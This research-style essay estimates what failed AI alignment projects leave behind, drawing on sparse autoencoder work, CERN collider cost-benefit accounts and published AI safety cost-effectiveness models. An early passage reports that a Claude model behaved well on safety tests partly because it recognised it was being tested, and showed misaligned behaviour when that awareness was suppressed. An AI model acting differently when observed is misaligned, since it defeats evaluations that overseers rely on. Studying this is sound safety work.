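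DeepMind's project can't claim this benefit, because Anthropic had already built SAEs for its own models. Anthropic also chose most of the concepts in advance, and DeepMind found linear probes more accurate in that situation, so a probe might have flagged the same records. SAEs may also have been unnecessary in an earlier case. According to Google DeepMind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests because it could often tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed that awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best suppression method came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't beat it.

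Other results from 2026 are worse for SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data built so that those features were known. A language model's true features are unknown, so its SAEs may do better or worse, but the result makes it hard to believe that an SAE's dictionary is complete.

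Some of the people involved have since built a successor, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Like an SAE, the system is trained to reconstruct activations from a form that people can read. It recovers about 60–80% of the variation in the activations. When AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with the new method found the cause more often than those without it. The descriptions can also include invented details, such as a king who doesn't appear in the text.

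Subhash Kantamneni was a lead author of both the 2025 negative result and the successor, and Marks was also an author of the successor. They brought experience of where SAEs fall short. Part of the infrastructure carried over too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, would host the new method along with more SAEs, so the site was evidently general enough to serve both.

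The main loss was effort. DeepMind's team felt that in the first six months after an influential 2023 paper on SAEs it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable, and much of the later work improved a measure the team no longer trusts. But some critics think the change of direction was also a loss. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted how their theories would be used, so a field that demands a practical use in advance may miss its most important discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the research that survives under the pragmatic approach will be whatever beats a simple baseline, whether or not it explains anything. If these critics are right, the negative result led some people to abandon a sound approach, and an evaluator should subtract that loss from the result's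 value.

### Parallel discoveries and forgotten work

Simultaneous discoveries give some idea of what would have happened without a particular project. While Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were working on their method, Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. Without the Anthropic project, the basic idea would therefore have appeared at about the same time, though perhaps without tests on the largest models. Several groups also reported negative results on SAEs within months of each other, so if DeepMind hadn't run its experiment, its team might have reached the same decision slightly later.

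There is no such comparison for MIRI's secret research. Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether another group has rediscovered it, and MIRI's staff could have found other work in AI safety if the project had never started.

Another problem is that people remember the byproducts that somebody used. In the discussion of the DeepMind report, one commenter described a group's 2023 comparison of simple ways to find meaningful directions in a model's activations. Subtracting the average activations of one class of examples from those of another worked very well. The group reported this only in a forum post and one figure of a longer paper, and the commenter now thought the results had deserved more attention. The SAE researchers later learned the importance of simple baselines for themselves. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes promising SAE results that repeatedly disappeared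 once the researchers found a strong simple method to compare against. The 2023 results were already public, but a list of the field's best-known byproducts would probably have left them out.

Estimates based only on the failed projects people remember can be much too high. Suppose 100 projects failed, and 20 of them left something that others used. If people remember 18 of those 20 but only 12 of the other 80, an evaluator who looked only at the remembered projects would put the chance that a failed project leaves something useful at 60% (18 of 30) instead of 20%.

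If the 40% in the running example came from projects people remembered and was three times too high, the "reusable byproducts only" rung would contribute about 0.08 points instead of 0.25. Moving the excess probability to "nothing usable" would lower the project's total from 3.23 points to about 3.06 and raise the price from $3.1 million to $3.3 million per point.

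## How research programmes outside AI have counted byproducts

The histories of alignment agendas show which byproducts people used, but not how much that use was worth. Economists have tried to estimate the value of byproducts in other fields. One detailed example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre underground ring on the French-Swiss border where physicists collide particles. The laboratory CERN built it between 1993 and 2008. In 2012, physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, the main piece still missing from the accepted theory of particles.

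Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, compared the LHC's costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025. Most of the benefits they counted were byproducts, such as trained people, free software and companies that had learned new techniques. They did not try to predict practical uses for the Higgs boson.

### The collider's accounts

Florio and colleagues add up benefits and costs year by year:

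NPV = Σ [(*SC* + *TE* + *HC* + *CU*) − (*K* + *LS* + *LO* + *O*)] / (1 + *r*)^*t* + *EXV*

NPV, the net present value, is total benefits minus total costs, with each year's figures converted to their value in 2013. *t* is the number of years since 2013 and the discount rate *r* is 3%, so a benefit of €100 in 2023 counts as about €74. The benefits are publications (*SC*), technological spillovers to companies and other organisations (*TE*), training (*HC*) and cultural effects such as visits (*CU*). The costs are capital (*K*), scientists' pay (*LS*), other staff's pay (*LO*) and operations (*O*). *EXV* is existence value, which is what people would pay just for the new knowledge to exist.

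To fill in the equation, the economists interviewed more than 1,500 people, including students, company managers and CERN's own experts, and read over a hundred documents. They assigned a probability distribution to each of 19 uncertain quantities. A computer then drew a value from each distribution and calculated the NPV, and repeated this 10,000 times.

| Entry | Average value (billion euros) | Share of the cost |
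|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.5 | 41% |
| Technological spillovers | 5.3 | 39% |
| Existence value | 3.2 | 24% |
| Cultural effects | 2.1 | 16% |
| Publications | 0.3 | 2% |
| All benefits | 16.4 | 121% |
| Cost, without scientists' pay | 13.5 | 100% |

The expected net value was 2.9 billion euros, and benefits exceeded costs in about 90% of the draws. That 90% reflects uncertainty about the 19 quantities but not about the method, because every draw used the same equation. The cost excludes dismantling the collider, for which there were no reliable figures.

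Without the existence value, the LHC's benefits come to €13.2 billion, slightly less than its cost. The byproducts therefore cover nearly all of the cost, but the total benefits exceed it only because people also value the knowledge that physicists built the LHC to find.

### How the accounts avoid double counting

Around 10,000 scientists work on the LHC's experiments. Florio and colleagues treat the value of these insiders' papers as equal to their pay and leave both out, as Florio and Sirtori had proposed. The €13.5 billion cost figure therefore excludes that pay. The publications entry is so small because it covers only papers by outsiders that cite the insiders' work, along with citations and downloads.

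Costs can be counted twice too. CERN provides some of the money for the separate international collaborations that run the experiments and keep their own accounts. That money appears in both CERN's spending and the collaborations', so the economists subtract CERN's contributions from the collaborations' totals. If an alignment project passed part of its grant to a partner that reported its own costs, the funder would need the same correction to avoid overstating the project's cost.

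The economists exclude the profit a company makes by selling magnets to CERN, because it is part of the price CERN paid. They count only the extra profit that suppliers later earn from other customers because of what they learned. Based on earlier surveys of CERN's suppliers, they assume that each euro of high-tech orders leads to three euros of additional sales over five years. At an average profit margin of 13.1%, this gives a benefit of about 39 cents per euro of orders. In similar studies of CERN and other research organisations, estimates of the additional sales per euro range from 1.2 to 4.5 euros.

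Visitors to CERN can also be counted twice, since many people both tour an experiment and see the permanent exhibitions. The economists estimated this overlap at 80%. They then attributed only 80% of CERN's visitors to the LHC, because some would have come anyway to see the rest of the laboratory.

These steps handle overlaps within an entry better than overlaps between entries. About 25,000 people outside particle physics, mostly in finance, used CERN's free data analysis program ROOT in 2013. Some of them may have learned it as students at CERN. If knowing ROOT helps them earn more, the training entry includes part of ROOT's value, and the software entry may include that part again. The moonshot's tools and the researchers who use them overlap in the same way.

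### What software users would have done otherwise

Free software accounts for about 62% of the technological spillovers, or €3.3 billion. Florio and colleagues value it at what its users would otherwise have spent. They assume that ROOT saves its users an average of €1,500 each per year. They note that the saving would be zero for anyone who could have used R, a free statistics program.

Most of the software's value comes from GEANT4, which simulates how particles pass through matter and has uses in medicine and space research. It cost about €35 million to develop. The economists assume that, without GEANT4, each research centre that had not helped to write it would have paid the same amount to develop an equivalent. The total saving by 2025 is about €2.8 billion, nearly as much as the LHC's entire expected net value.

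That baseline is generous because thirty-eight centres had already shared the work of writing GEANT4, so the others would more plausibly have shared the cost of a replacement or used something simpler. An alignment evaluator could make the same mistake by crediting a project with the cost of ten safety tests because ten laboratories use the one it built. If one of those laboratories would otherwise have built and released a similar test, the project saved the cost of only one.

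### Unpredictable uses and the value of knowing

Florio and colleagues set the value of unpredictable uses to zero, because nobody can give probabilities for uses that nobody has imagined. Satellite navigation now relies on relativity, but an economist a century ago could not have estimated that benefit from Einstein's papers. Florio and colleagues suspect that zero is too low, but chose it to keep pure speculation out of the total. They were similarly cautious about publications, assuming that the LHC would discover nothing else important before 2025.

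Estimating existence value requires a survey but no prediction about practical uses. Interviewers asked 1,027 university students in Italy, France, Spain and the UK whether they would pay €0.50, €1, €2 or nothing each year for 30 years to support the LHC's research. About 73% were willing to pay something. The economists applied the students' answers to adults with degrees and assumed that everyone else would pay nothing, which probably makes the result too low. But the students did not actually have to pay, and people often say in a questionnaire that they would pay more than they really would.

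The survey answers may also include the benefits that the economists had set to zero. A student might offer €2 a year partly in the hope that the research will lead to new medicines, and the economists acknowledge that the answers may mix the two motives. This doesn't count anything twice, because the separate entry for unpredictable uses is zero, but it does make the accounts more speculative than they seem.

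### Training measured by pay

The largest benefit is the training of about 36,800 young researchers (19,400 students and 17,400 postdocs). Florio and colleagues value this training as the extra pay the researchers earn over a 40-year career because they worked on the LHC. It totals €5.5 billion, or about €150,000 per researcher.

The economists surveyed 384 current and former LHC students and asked how much they thought the LHC had raised or would raise their pay. Ideally, they would have compared former students with similar people who trained elsewhere, but they had no such comparison group because most of the students had arrived after experiments began and had not been working for long. Students who already had jobs gave an average of 9.3%. The economists added about 2.5 percentage points because some students had moved into better-paid work in industry and elsewhere, bringing the total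 premium to 11.8%.

The 9.3% salary premium is an opinion, because the people surveyed could not observe what they would have earned without the LHC. Current and former students gave similar answers, which the economists took as a sign that both were well informed about the job market, but both groups could also have overestimated the value of their training. The economists applied the premium to US salaries, although respondents came from 52 countries, many of which presumably pay less.

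The premium may also partly reflect selection. Students who get a place at CERN were probably unusually able or determined before they arrived, so they might have earned more than their peers anyway. If the training entry is proportional to the premium and nothing else changes, the LHC's expected net value falls to zero at a premium of about 5.6%. This would happen if just over half of the reported premium came from the students' own ability.

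Even a real increase in pay can be larger than the benefit to the public. Economists use higher pay as a measure of that benefit because it partly reflects skills that make someone more productive. But Florio and colleagues also include the effect of CERN's reputation. If an employer hires a CERN graduate over an equally good applicant because of that reputation, the graduate gains pay that the other applicant loses.

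In alignment, higher pay can accompany less useful work, as with the researcher who leaves for advertising. The move into better-paid work raised the LHC's salary premium from 9.3% to 11.8%, but a similar move would often be a loss for alignment.

### The upgrade and later colliders

CERN is upgrading the LHC to produce five to seven times as many collisions. *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a Big Science Center* (Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the upgrade using much the same method, with 15 uncertain quantities and 50,000 draws. It found a 94% chance of a positive net value.

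However, the 94% covers the entire programme from 1993 to 2038, including the original collider. A government deciding whether to pay for the upgrade needs to know what the upgrade adds. Bastianin and colleagues estimate this by comparing the programme with one in which CERN runs the existing collider until about 2031 and then stops.

| Billion Swiss francs | With the upgrade | Without it | Difference |
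|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 25.6 | 20.5 | 5.2 |
| Costs | 22.3 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Net value | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Benefits per franc spent | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.76 |

The upgrade looks like a better investment than the programme as a whole because it uses a tunnel and equipment that CERN has already paid for. But the simulation covered only the programme with the upgrade, so it gives no probability for this comparison. Funders should make a similar comparison when an alignment team asks for a second grant, between the world with the grant and one in which the team stops but its existing byproducts remain.

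Training makes up 40% of the upgrade's additional benefits. The programme trains 40,567 young researchers with the upgrade and 20,770 without it. Bastianin and colleagues expect that the additional researchers would otherwise have worked on different projects at CERN or elsewhere. Some of those projects would probably have raised their pay too, so the upgrade shouldn't get credit for their full pay premium.

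The 94% is not independent support for the earlier 90%. Bastianin and colleagues take their costs and benefits up to 2014 from the first study, along with its 11.8% premium, which they vary only between 11.3% and 12.3%. None of their 50,000 draws therefore uses a premium as low as 6%. They also assume that no supplier loses money from working with CERN, cutting off the negative part of a distribution with a mean of 13%, which raises the average profit margin to about 15%. A cautious alignment estimate would keep the negative part, since some byproducts do harm.

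Their results depend heavily on cost. If the total cost is 11% higher than planned, the chance of a positive net value drops to 80%. They estimate that the LHC without the upgrade has a net value of only 1.1 billion francs, much less than the €2.9 billion in the first study, although the two cover different periods.

CERN now hopes to build a larger machine, the Future Circular Collider. In *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report*, Benedikt, Zimmermann and Auchmann (2025) say that its benefits exceed its costs even under the most conservative conditions. CERN (2026) makes a similar claim in a brochure and lists training, spin-off companies and open software among the benefits. CERN staff helped produce *Socio-economic impacts of the lepton collider-based research infrastructure* (2025), an assessment for the same project. They know the data best, but CERN wants the collider, so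 an outside check would be valuable.

### Energy research and its failures

The US National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) is more useful for understanding failed research. Congress had asked whether the Department of Energy's research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels since 1978 had been worth the money. The council prepared 39 case studies, including some of failed and abandoned projects, and sorted the benefits into three categories.

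| Category | What happened to the technology | Possible equivalent in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Realised benefits | It works, and conditions favour its use | A safety test that developers already run |
| Option benefits | It works, but people would use it only if prices or policies changed | A monitoring method that developers would adopt only if the law required it |
| Knowledge benefits | It is unfinished, it failed, or nobody will ever use it | A record of why an approach failed |

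In this scheme, a failed technology can have only knowledge benefits. The council's examples include a Stirling heat pump and a Stirling car engine. The council argued that failures generate considerable knowledge and that a research programme with no failures would be too conservative. But it gave dollar totals mainly for realised benefits and described most of the knowledge in words.

In the running example, an evaluator who put numbers only on working methods would count full success and the limited method, for a total of 2.9 points. They would describe the other byproducts and the negative result but leave their combined 0.33 points out of the total. This keeps guesswork out of the total, but a funder comparing totals could easily forget the description.

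The option category would be useful in an alignment estimate because a method that works but costs too much for developers to adopt has a very different value from one that doesn't work. For a method that works but is too expensive, the evaluator can ask what kind of law or incident would lead developers to use it, and how likely that is to happen before the method becomes obsolete.

The National Research Council estimated that the efficiency programmes it reviewed had produced realised economic benefits of about $30 billion, while all of the US Department of Energy's efficiency research had cost roughly $7 billion. Most of the benefits came from three fairly modest projects on buildings, which a small random sample could easily have missed. The council chose its case studies by judgement, and those on efficiency covered only about a fifth of the spending. But because it compared their benefits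 with the cost of the entire programme, forgotten failures couldn't make the research look better than it was. An evaluator of past alignment research could do the same by comparing the byproducts people remember with the cost of every project the funder supported.

Fossil energy research cost $6.0 billion from 1978 to 1986 and produced $3.4 billion in realised economic benefits. From 1986 to 2000 it cost $4.5 billion and produced $7.4 billion in realised benefits. The council warned that looking only at realised benefits favours older projects, which have had more time to produce them.

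To estimate what would have happened anyway, the council compared each new technology with the next-best alternative instead of the average one already in use. It also usually assumed that a private company would have developed the same technology five years later. If the evaluator in the running example counted only the first five of the ten years for which the byproducts are useful, the total before allowing for rivals would fall from 3.23 points to about 3.20. The drop is small because, at the example's loss rate, the byproducts provide most of their value in those five years.

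The National Research Council has a stricter rule for unplanned spin-offs. In Appendix D, it excludes unintended improvements to unrelated technologies from the economic benefits unless there is a strong case that one line of research produces more of them than others do, and even then it counts only the excess. A funder choosing between two alignment projects could treat researcher training the same way. If both projects would train the same number of equally good researchers, the training is no reason to prefer either one, however valuable it is.

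The same appendix gives an example of double counting. A new device makes it cheaper for a power station to meet a fixed pollution limit. The saving is an economic benefit, but the air is no cleaner, because the station had to meet the limit anyway. If the device leads the government to set a stricter limit, the cleaner air does count. Similarly, a tool that makes a legally required AI safety test cheaper saves money without reducing risk, unless developers spend the savings on more testing or a regulator requires a harder test.

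The council could seldom separate the department's contribution to a benefit from that of the companies and agencies that worked with it. It also found that the department's managers had no consistent method for estimating benefits and often overstated the economic ones.

### Using these methods for alignment

An alignment evaluator can begin, as Florio and colleagues do, with the groups of people who benefit. For a moonshot, these might be developers who use its tools, researchers who leave for other alignment work, and funders who learn from its negative result. The evaluator can then ask what each group would have done without the project, a question that a list of papers and datasets doesn't prompt. An output that no group uses would drop out of the estimate.

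The collider's prices are much less useful. A licence fee shows what a program is worth to its buyer, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm don't buy safety tools. Developers might therefore pay little for a tool that greatly reduces the risk, and a lot for one that makes their systems more capable and more dangerous. Existence value does not belong in an estimate measured in points. The training entry, at 41% of cost, is a ratio of euros to euros, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate how many points a $10 million project will get from the researchers it trains.

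The LHC also found the Higgs boson, so its accounts don't show what a failed project leaves behind. Some of its cultural benefits came from that success, since the economists valued news coverage from only two dates, the first run and the announcement of the discovery. Bastianin and colleagues argue that a project can fail to make the discovery it was designed for and still produce trained people and spillovers. This is convincing for a collider that runs for decades and finds nothing new, and perhaps for an alignment team that completes its experiments and gets a disappointing answer, but it doesn't clearly apply to a project that stops halfway.

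Florio and Sirtori describe a collider that was never finished, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, originally budgeted at $4.4 billion. After workers had dug 23.5 kilometres of tunnel and the project had spent $2 billion, the estimated cost rose to $11 billion and Congress cancelled it in 1993. It resembles a failed moonshot more closely than the LHC does, but neither collider study puts a value on what the Texas project left behind. Doing so would require tracing its former staff and suppliers and comparing their later work with that of similar people who had never been involved.

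## What published AI safety models do with partial outcomes

The collider studies list byproducts in detail but value them in money. Models of AI safety work use more suitable units, such as the risk of extinction or years of useful research, but they leave out most of what a failed project might produce. The corrections to the running example suggest six questions to ask about each model:

1. Does it allow more than two outcomes?
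2. Does it list byproducts?
3. Does it avoid counting the same benefit twice?
4. Does it allow for dependence between uncertain quantities?
5. Does it allow for obsolescence?
6. Does it value negative results?

Few models have been published. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a particular charity would reduce extinction risk from AI. Respondents pointed to some 2021 models by Nuño Sempere and, later, to an analysis of AI safety YouTube channels. Austin, from the funding platform Manifund, guessed that large funders have little incentive to publish their analyses, because they will get money either way and publishing exposes them to criticism. The published models may therefore be simpler than the ones funders use in private.

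### Full value, nothing or harm

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a tool for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. A user enters a range of plausible values for each input, such as a project's cost or the yearly risk of extinction. The tool then runs 150,000 simulations, each with values drawn from these ranges. Whether the project works is also set at random in each simulation. If it works, the simulation records the project's full value, and otherwise zero or a negative value.

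Rethink Priorities wanted donors to see how often a project achieves nothing. Multiplying every result by the chance of success would be simpler, but it would hide that risk. Allowing for harm also improves on the two-outcome estimate, since safety research can make things worse.

Users reported that Rethink Priorities' tool had a default 97.3% chance of no effect for an AI "megaproject" costing between $8 billion and $28 billion. If the project did have an effect, there was a 70% chance that it was good, so the chance of a good outcome was about 1.9% and the chance of a bad one about 0.8%. A bad outcome raised extinction risk by 30% as much as a good one lowered it, so the project's expected reduction in extinction risk was about 1.6% of the reduction from a good outcome. Rethink Priorities told users to take the defaults lightly because it had concentrated on building a general tool.

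In this structure, the running example would be worth 2.0 points instead of 3.23. The missing 1.23 points come from the limited method, the reusable byproducts and the negative result, which would all count as "no effect". The value varies between successful runs mainly because humanity's future differs between them. It is far larger in a run where people survive for a long time and settle other star systems quickly than in one where they don't. None of this variation comes from some research projects getting further than others.

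A user could get around the problem by averaging the partial outcomes first. The top three rungs of the ladder have a combined probability of 55% and contribute 3.15 points, so the user could enter a 55% chance of an effect worth 5.7 points. The expected value would then be right except for the negative result. But the user would still have to build the ladder first, and the simulation would wrongly treat a 5.7-point success as a typical outcome.

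The tool's zeros also cover two situations. In some runs the project fails. In others it works, but no catastrophe would have happened anyway, or one happens despite it. One user was surprised that the megaproject had no effect in more than 99.6% of runs, which meant that all its value came from fewer than 600 of the 150,000. When the model includes the distant future, Rethink Priorities found that the average for existential risk work switches between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next, and stabilizes only after billions of runs. Measuring in points avoids some of this noise, because a project that lowers the probability of catastrophe gets credit even in worlds where none would have happened anyway.

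The tool draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities lists this as a limitation and notes that if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread through space quickly, the expected value of work on existential risk could be massively negative. The model also can't represent the link discussed earlier between why a project fails and how valuable its byproducts are, because it gives failed projects no byproducts.

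The tool accounts for obsolescence only by assuming that a project changes the level of risk for a few decades, not permanently. This limits how long the benefit lasts, but it doesn't distinguish a research tool that stops working after a year from a concept that stays useful for twenty.

A separate part of the tool values research by how much it improves later funding, much like the value-of-information calculation for a negative result. But it covers only global health and animal welfare, and it is designed for research that finds something better. To value a trial that showed a programme was worse than people thought, such as GiveWell's study of No Lean Season, a user could enter the programme's lower, corrected effectiveness as the starting point.

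### Research years as a unit

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 models estimate the value of programmes that bring people into research. New researchers are the byproduct that is hardest to find in the Rethink Priorities tool. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours), done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the ability of an AI system to resist inputs designed to fool it.

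The model adjusts for anyone who doesn't match this description. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, while an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of an hour. The calculation for one participant is:

QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *d*(*t*) × *q*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to 60

Here *s* is the adjustment for the type of researcher and *a* is ability. For each year *t*, *h* is the amount of research, *r* is its relevance, *p* is productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* is the discount for later research, and *q* is the chance that the person still works in AI. The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it.

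The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, from two years after the programme until year 60. Without the programme, these students would study topics with no relevance to safety. If we ignore the other adjustments, each student produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the programme produces 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

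The full model values research next year at 20% less than research today. Applying only this discount to the simple example reduces each career from 58 years to the equivalent of about 2.9, because most of the work is decades away. The result falls from 58 QARYs per $1 million to about 2.9.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Points each QARY must be worth to meet a limit of $3 million per point |
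|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | 0.001 |
| One year of a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | 0.002 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | 0.002 |
| Five years of a talented PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | 0.010 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 | 0.071 |

The last column, calculated from the model's results and the running example's funding limit, shows what the funder would have to believe about the value of a research year.

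The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for high school students that also gave them scholarships. It scores badly in the model because it cost a lot per student and its participants would not start research for years, whereas the student group includes PhD students, who start sooner. But the model counts only technical AI safety research, while Atlas had broader aims, and the modellers didn't discuss their inputs with its main organisers. The modellers tried to compensate by being optimistic where they were very unsure.

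Most of the inputs were quick guesses that the modellers later adjusted. The most important input is the relevance of different research topics, and two plausible views of it could change the final result by a factor of a thousand. The Center for AI Safety's estimates for professionals show how sensitive the method is. A social event at a machine learning conference cost $5,200 and scored 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, because the modellers assumed that it very slightly changed what many established researchers studied afterwards.

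### Why QARYs and research results don't add up

A QARY measures the input to research, so two equally able scientists who spend a year on the same topic each contribute one QARY, even if one finds a method for detecting deception and the other finds nothing. The weights for ability and relevance may reflect how useful such work is on average, but the model has no separate entries for success, partial success and failure.

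Suppose a moonshot trains a researcher who later does three QARYs of work and produces a tool worth 0.3 points. (These figures are invented and separate from the running example.) An evaluator can't add three QARYs to 0.3 points because the units differ. Converting the QARYs at 0.1 points each would make the units match, but the total of 0.6 points would still be wrong. The work is worth 0.3 points because it produced the tool, so the total counts the same benefit as both labour and output.

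QARYs are safer to use for work that the estimate doesn't value elsewhere. An evaluator could use them to value the work trainees do after the moonshot ends, provided no other entry includes the results of that work. The moonshot's own staff years should stay out of the total for the same reason that staff wages do.

The Center for AI Safety considered measuring the reduction in existential risk directly, which would make different kinds of work easier to compare. It decided that this required strong assumptions about how research lowers risk, whereas data on careers and topics are easier to collect. It suggested that a funder could instead choose a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. That would keep the funder consistent, but it assumes that every research year is equally valuable. The hundredth researcher on a problem may add less than the first, or a group may achieve nothing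 until it crosses a threshold. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that the models could miss threshold effects.

The model compares each programme with what participants would otherwise do, which removes one source of overlap, but it may miss interactions between programmes. If a student joins a university group and then receives a stipend, both programmes could claim the same career, as the four organisations in Joey Savoie's example claimed the same donation.

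The model handles dependence between variables well in one place. Students who become researchers are probably more able than those who don't, so multiplying the average student's ability by the average chance of a research career could give the wrong answer. The modellers instead estimate ability given that the student becomes a researcher. Valuing byproducts given that the project failed uses the same method.

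The 20% discount depends on when research is done, not on how long its results stay useful. Two papers written this year get the same discount even if one is out of date within months. The modellers chose 20% because new research fields often grow exponentially, which gives people who join early more influence. They thought 30% was plausible too, and noted that others might prefer later research because it could use more advanced AI models. They expect research on benchmarks and evaluations to survive changes in AI architecture, which may be right for the general methods but is less likely for a particular test.

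### Careers and smooth returns

A model can give credit for partial progress without listing any outcomes. The main one in *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* assumes that the total reduction in risk rises with the logarithm of the number of people in the field, reaching 20 percentage points at 100,000 people. If the current number is *n*, a curve of this kind gives:

reduction from one more person = 20% × ln((*n* + 1) / *n*) / ln(100,000)

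For a workforce of 350, this is about 0.005 percentage points, or the 49 microdooms mentioned earlier. For 1,100 people, it falls to about 16 microdooms. The running example's corrected entry for trained researchers is 1.1 points before the later deductions. That would be equivalent to about two additional careers with a workforce of 350 and seven with 1,100.

On the same curve, the first 350 people reduce risk by about 10 percentage points in total, an average of 290 microdooms each, which is almost six times the value of the next person. An evaluator who values a moonshot's trainees at the field's average would therefore greatly overestimate what they add.

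Cotton-Barratt's model of all-or-nothing problems also produces a smooth curve, so such a curve isn't evidence that partial progress is valuable. An evaluator can use the curve to estimate the average value of a career, but not the value of a failed project.

A second version of the model lets the value of careers vary, assuming that 10% of people have 90% of the impact and that the existing 350 researchers reduce risk by 10 percentage points in total. The median researcher then averts 31 microdooms, but the mean is 286, higher than the figure at the 90th percentile. This is the same skew as in the returns to innovation, and it would make the value of one moonshot's trainees very uncertain. A third version assumes that risk falls linearly by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, which makes each new career worth 10 microdooms.

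None of the three versions tracks what happens to a researcher's results. A commenter thought that most research probably loses much of its impact soon after publication, and that some of it would have appeared later anyway. Using one total for a whole career avoids double counting, as long as the evaluator doesn't add separate entries for the tools and concepts the researcher produces.

Hazem (2026), then a university student deciding what to do, makes a more detailed career estimate in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* He assumes that each doubling of the field's total research effort cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5% of its current level. The idea came from comments on a 2022 estimate by Jordan Taylor, one of which pointed out that dividing the field's whole effect by the number of researchers overstates what one more person would add.

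Hazem expects a career to end when AGI arrives, because the problem will then be either solved or no longer solvable. His default assumptions leave 3.6 years of work for a student graduating in 2029. He adjusts this for inexperience to 1.7 years, out of a field total of about 15,000. He also assumes only 30% of the contribution is additional, since somebody else might have taken the job.

Hazem's default result is equivalent to giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. In terms of risk, it is a few hundredths of a microdoom, more than a thousand times lower than the 49 microdooms from the logarithmic model. Much of the difference comes from a 0.75% probability of catastrophe, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group told him its real estimate was 25%. With that figure, the result would be about 33 times higher, or roughly one microdoom. Hazem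 has since said he endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The estimate connects some of its inputs, so changing the date of AGI changes both the length of the career and the value of donating to global health instead. It treats obsolescence more crudely, with all safety work losing its value on the day AGI arrives. That would exclude the case in which an early tool is most useful, when developers use it to check research by advanced AI systems.

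Another omission raised in the discussion was the possibility that safety research does harm. Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research had been harmful because it sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. Yudkowsky thought it was hard for safety work even to be neutral, since useless work still distracts people. Hazem suggested a version with a 90% chance that doubling the effort cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%, which averages to a cut of 8%. Another commenter recommended the 2023 Rethink Priorities tool as a model and said its default for a small AI project was a 96.4% chance of no effect. Dickens replied that understanding why past work did harm was more important than adjusting the inputs. His advice is good for someone choosing a career, but a funder still needs a numerical estimate of the harm.

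### A distribution for a whole fund

Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026 to divide donations between other charitable funds. Its new model treats uncertainty in much more detail than the 2023 tool. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, each fund has a distribution of possible results based on thousands to millions of simulations, so the model can represent outcomes other than full success, no effect and harm.

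Rethink Priorities builds a framework for each fund, asks the fund for data where possible, and fills gaps with existing research and expert opinion. It also estimates how quickly the fund's effectiveness would fall as it received more money. The grid of results covers six time periods and eight attitudes to risk. This is useful for dividing a large budget between funds, but each estimate averages over everything a fund supports. If an AI safety fund backed one moonshot and nine conventional projects, its estimate wouldn't show what the moonshot would produce if it failed.

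The 2026 model reduces the value of later effects with "wash-out" factors. A donor's worldview, or set of moral and factual assumptions, includes a factor from 0 to 1 for each time period. The factor is lower if the donor thinks effects will fade or the future will be smaller than the estimate assumes. Each fund also has a separate multiplier for how AI could change its effectiveness, either by speeding up its work or by making that work unnecessary. These settings can represent obsolescence only for a whole fund, so software and trained researchers in the same fund would lose value at the same rate. A donor would also have to avoid counting the same loss in both settings.

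Other settings reduce the influence of extreme results. In one example from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, results up to the 97.5th percentile keep their full weight. Above that, the weight falls quickly, reaching 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. The weight between the 97.5th and 99.9th percentiles is:

weight = e^(−ln(100) × (*p* − 97.5) / 1.5)

where *p* is the percentile. The model then divides by the average weight.

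This rule would reduce the total for the running example's ladder from 3.23 points to about 2.4. The 5% chance of full success loses almost half its weight because it lies at the top of the distribution, while the partial outcomes keep theirs. If the project instead had a 1% chance of a success worth 200 points, with the other 4% moved to "nothing usable", the expected value would still be 3.23. The rule would reduce it to about 1.2, with full success contributing less than 0.01 points. A sceptical donor would therefore be paying almost entirely for partial outcomes and byproducts, and a model that left these out would make the project look worthless to that donor.

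The rule both corrects for noise and favors safer bets, as does ranking projects by a low percentile. The running example's estimates have already been shrunk to correct for noise, so a donor should apply the rule to them only to express a preference for safer bets.

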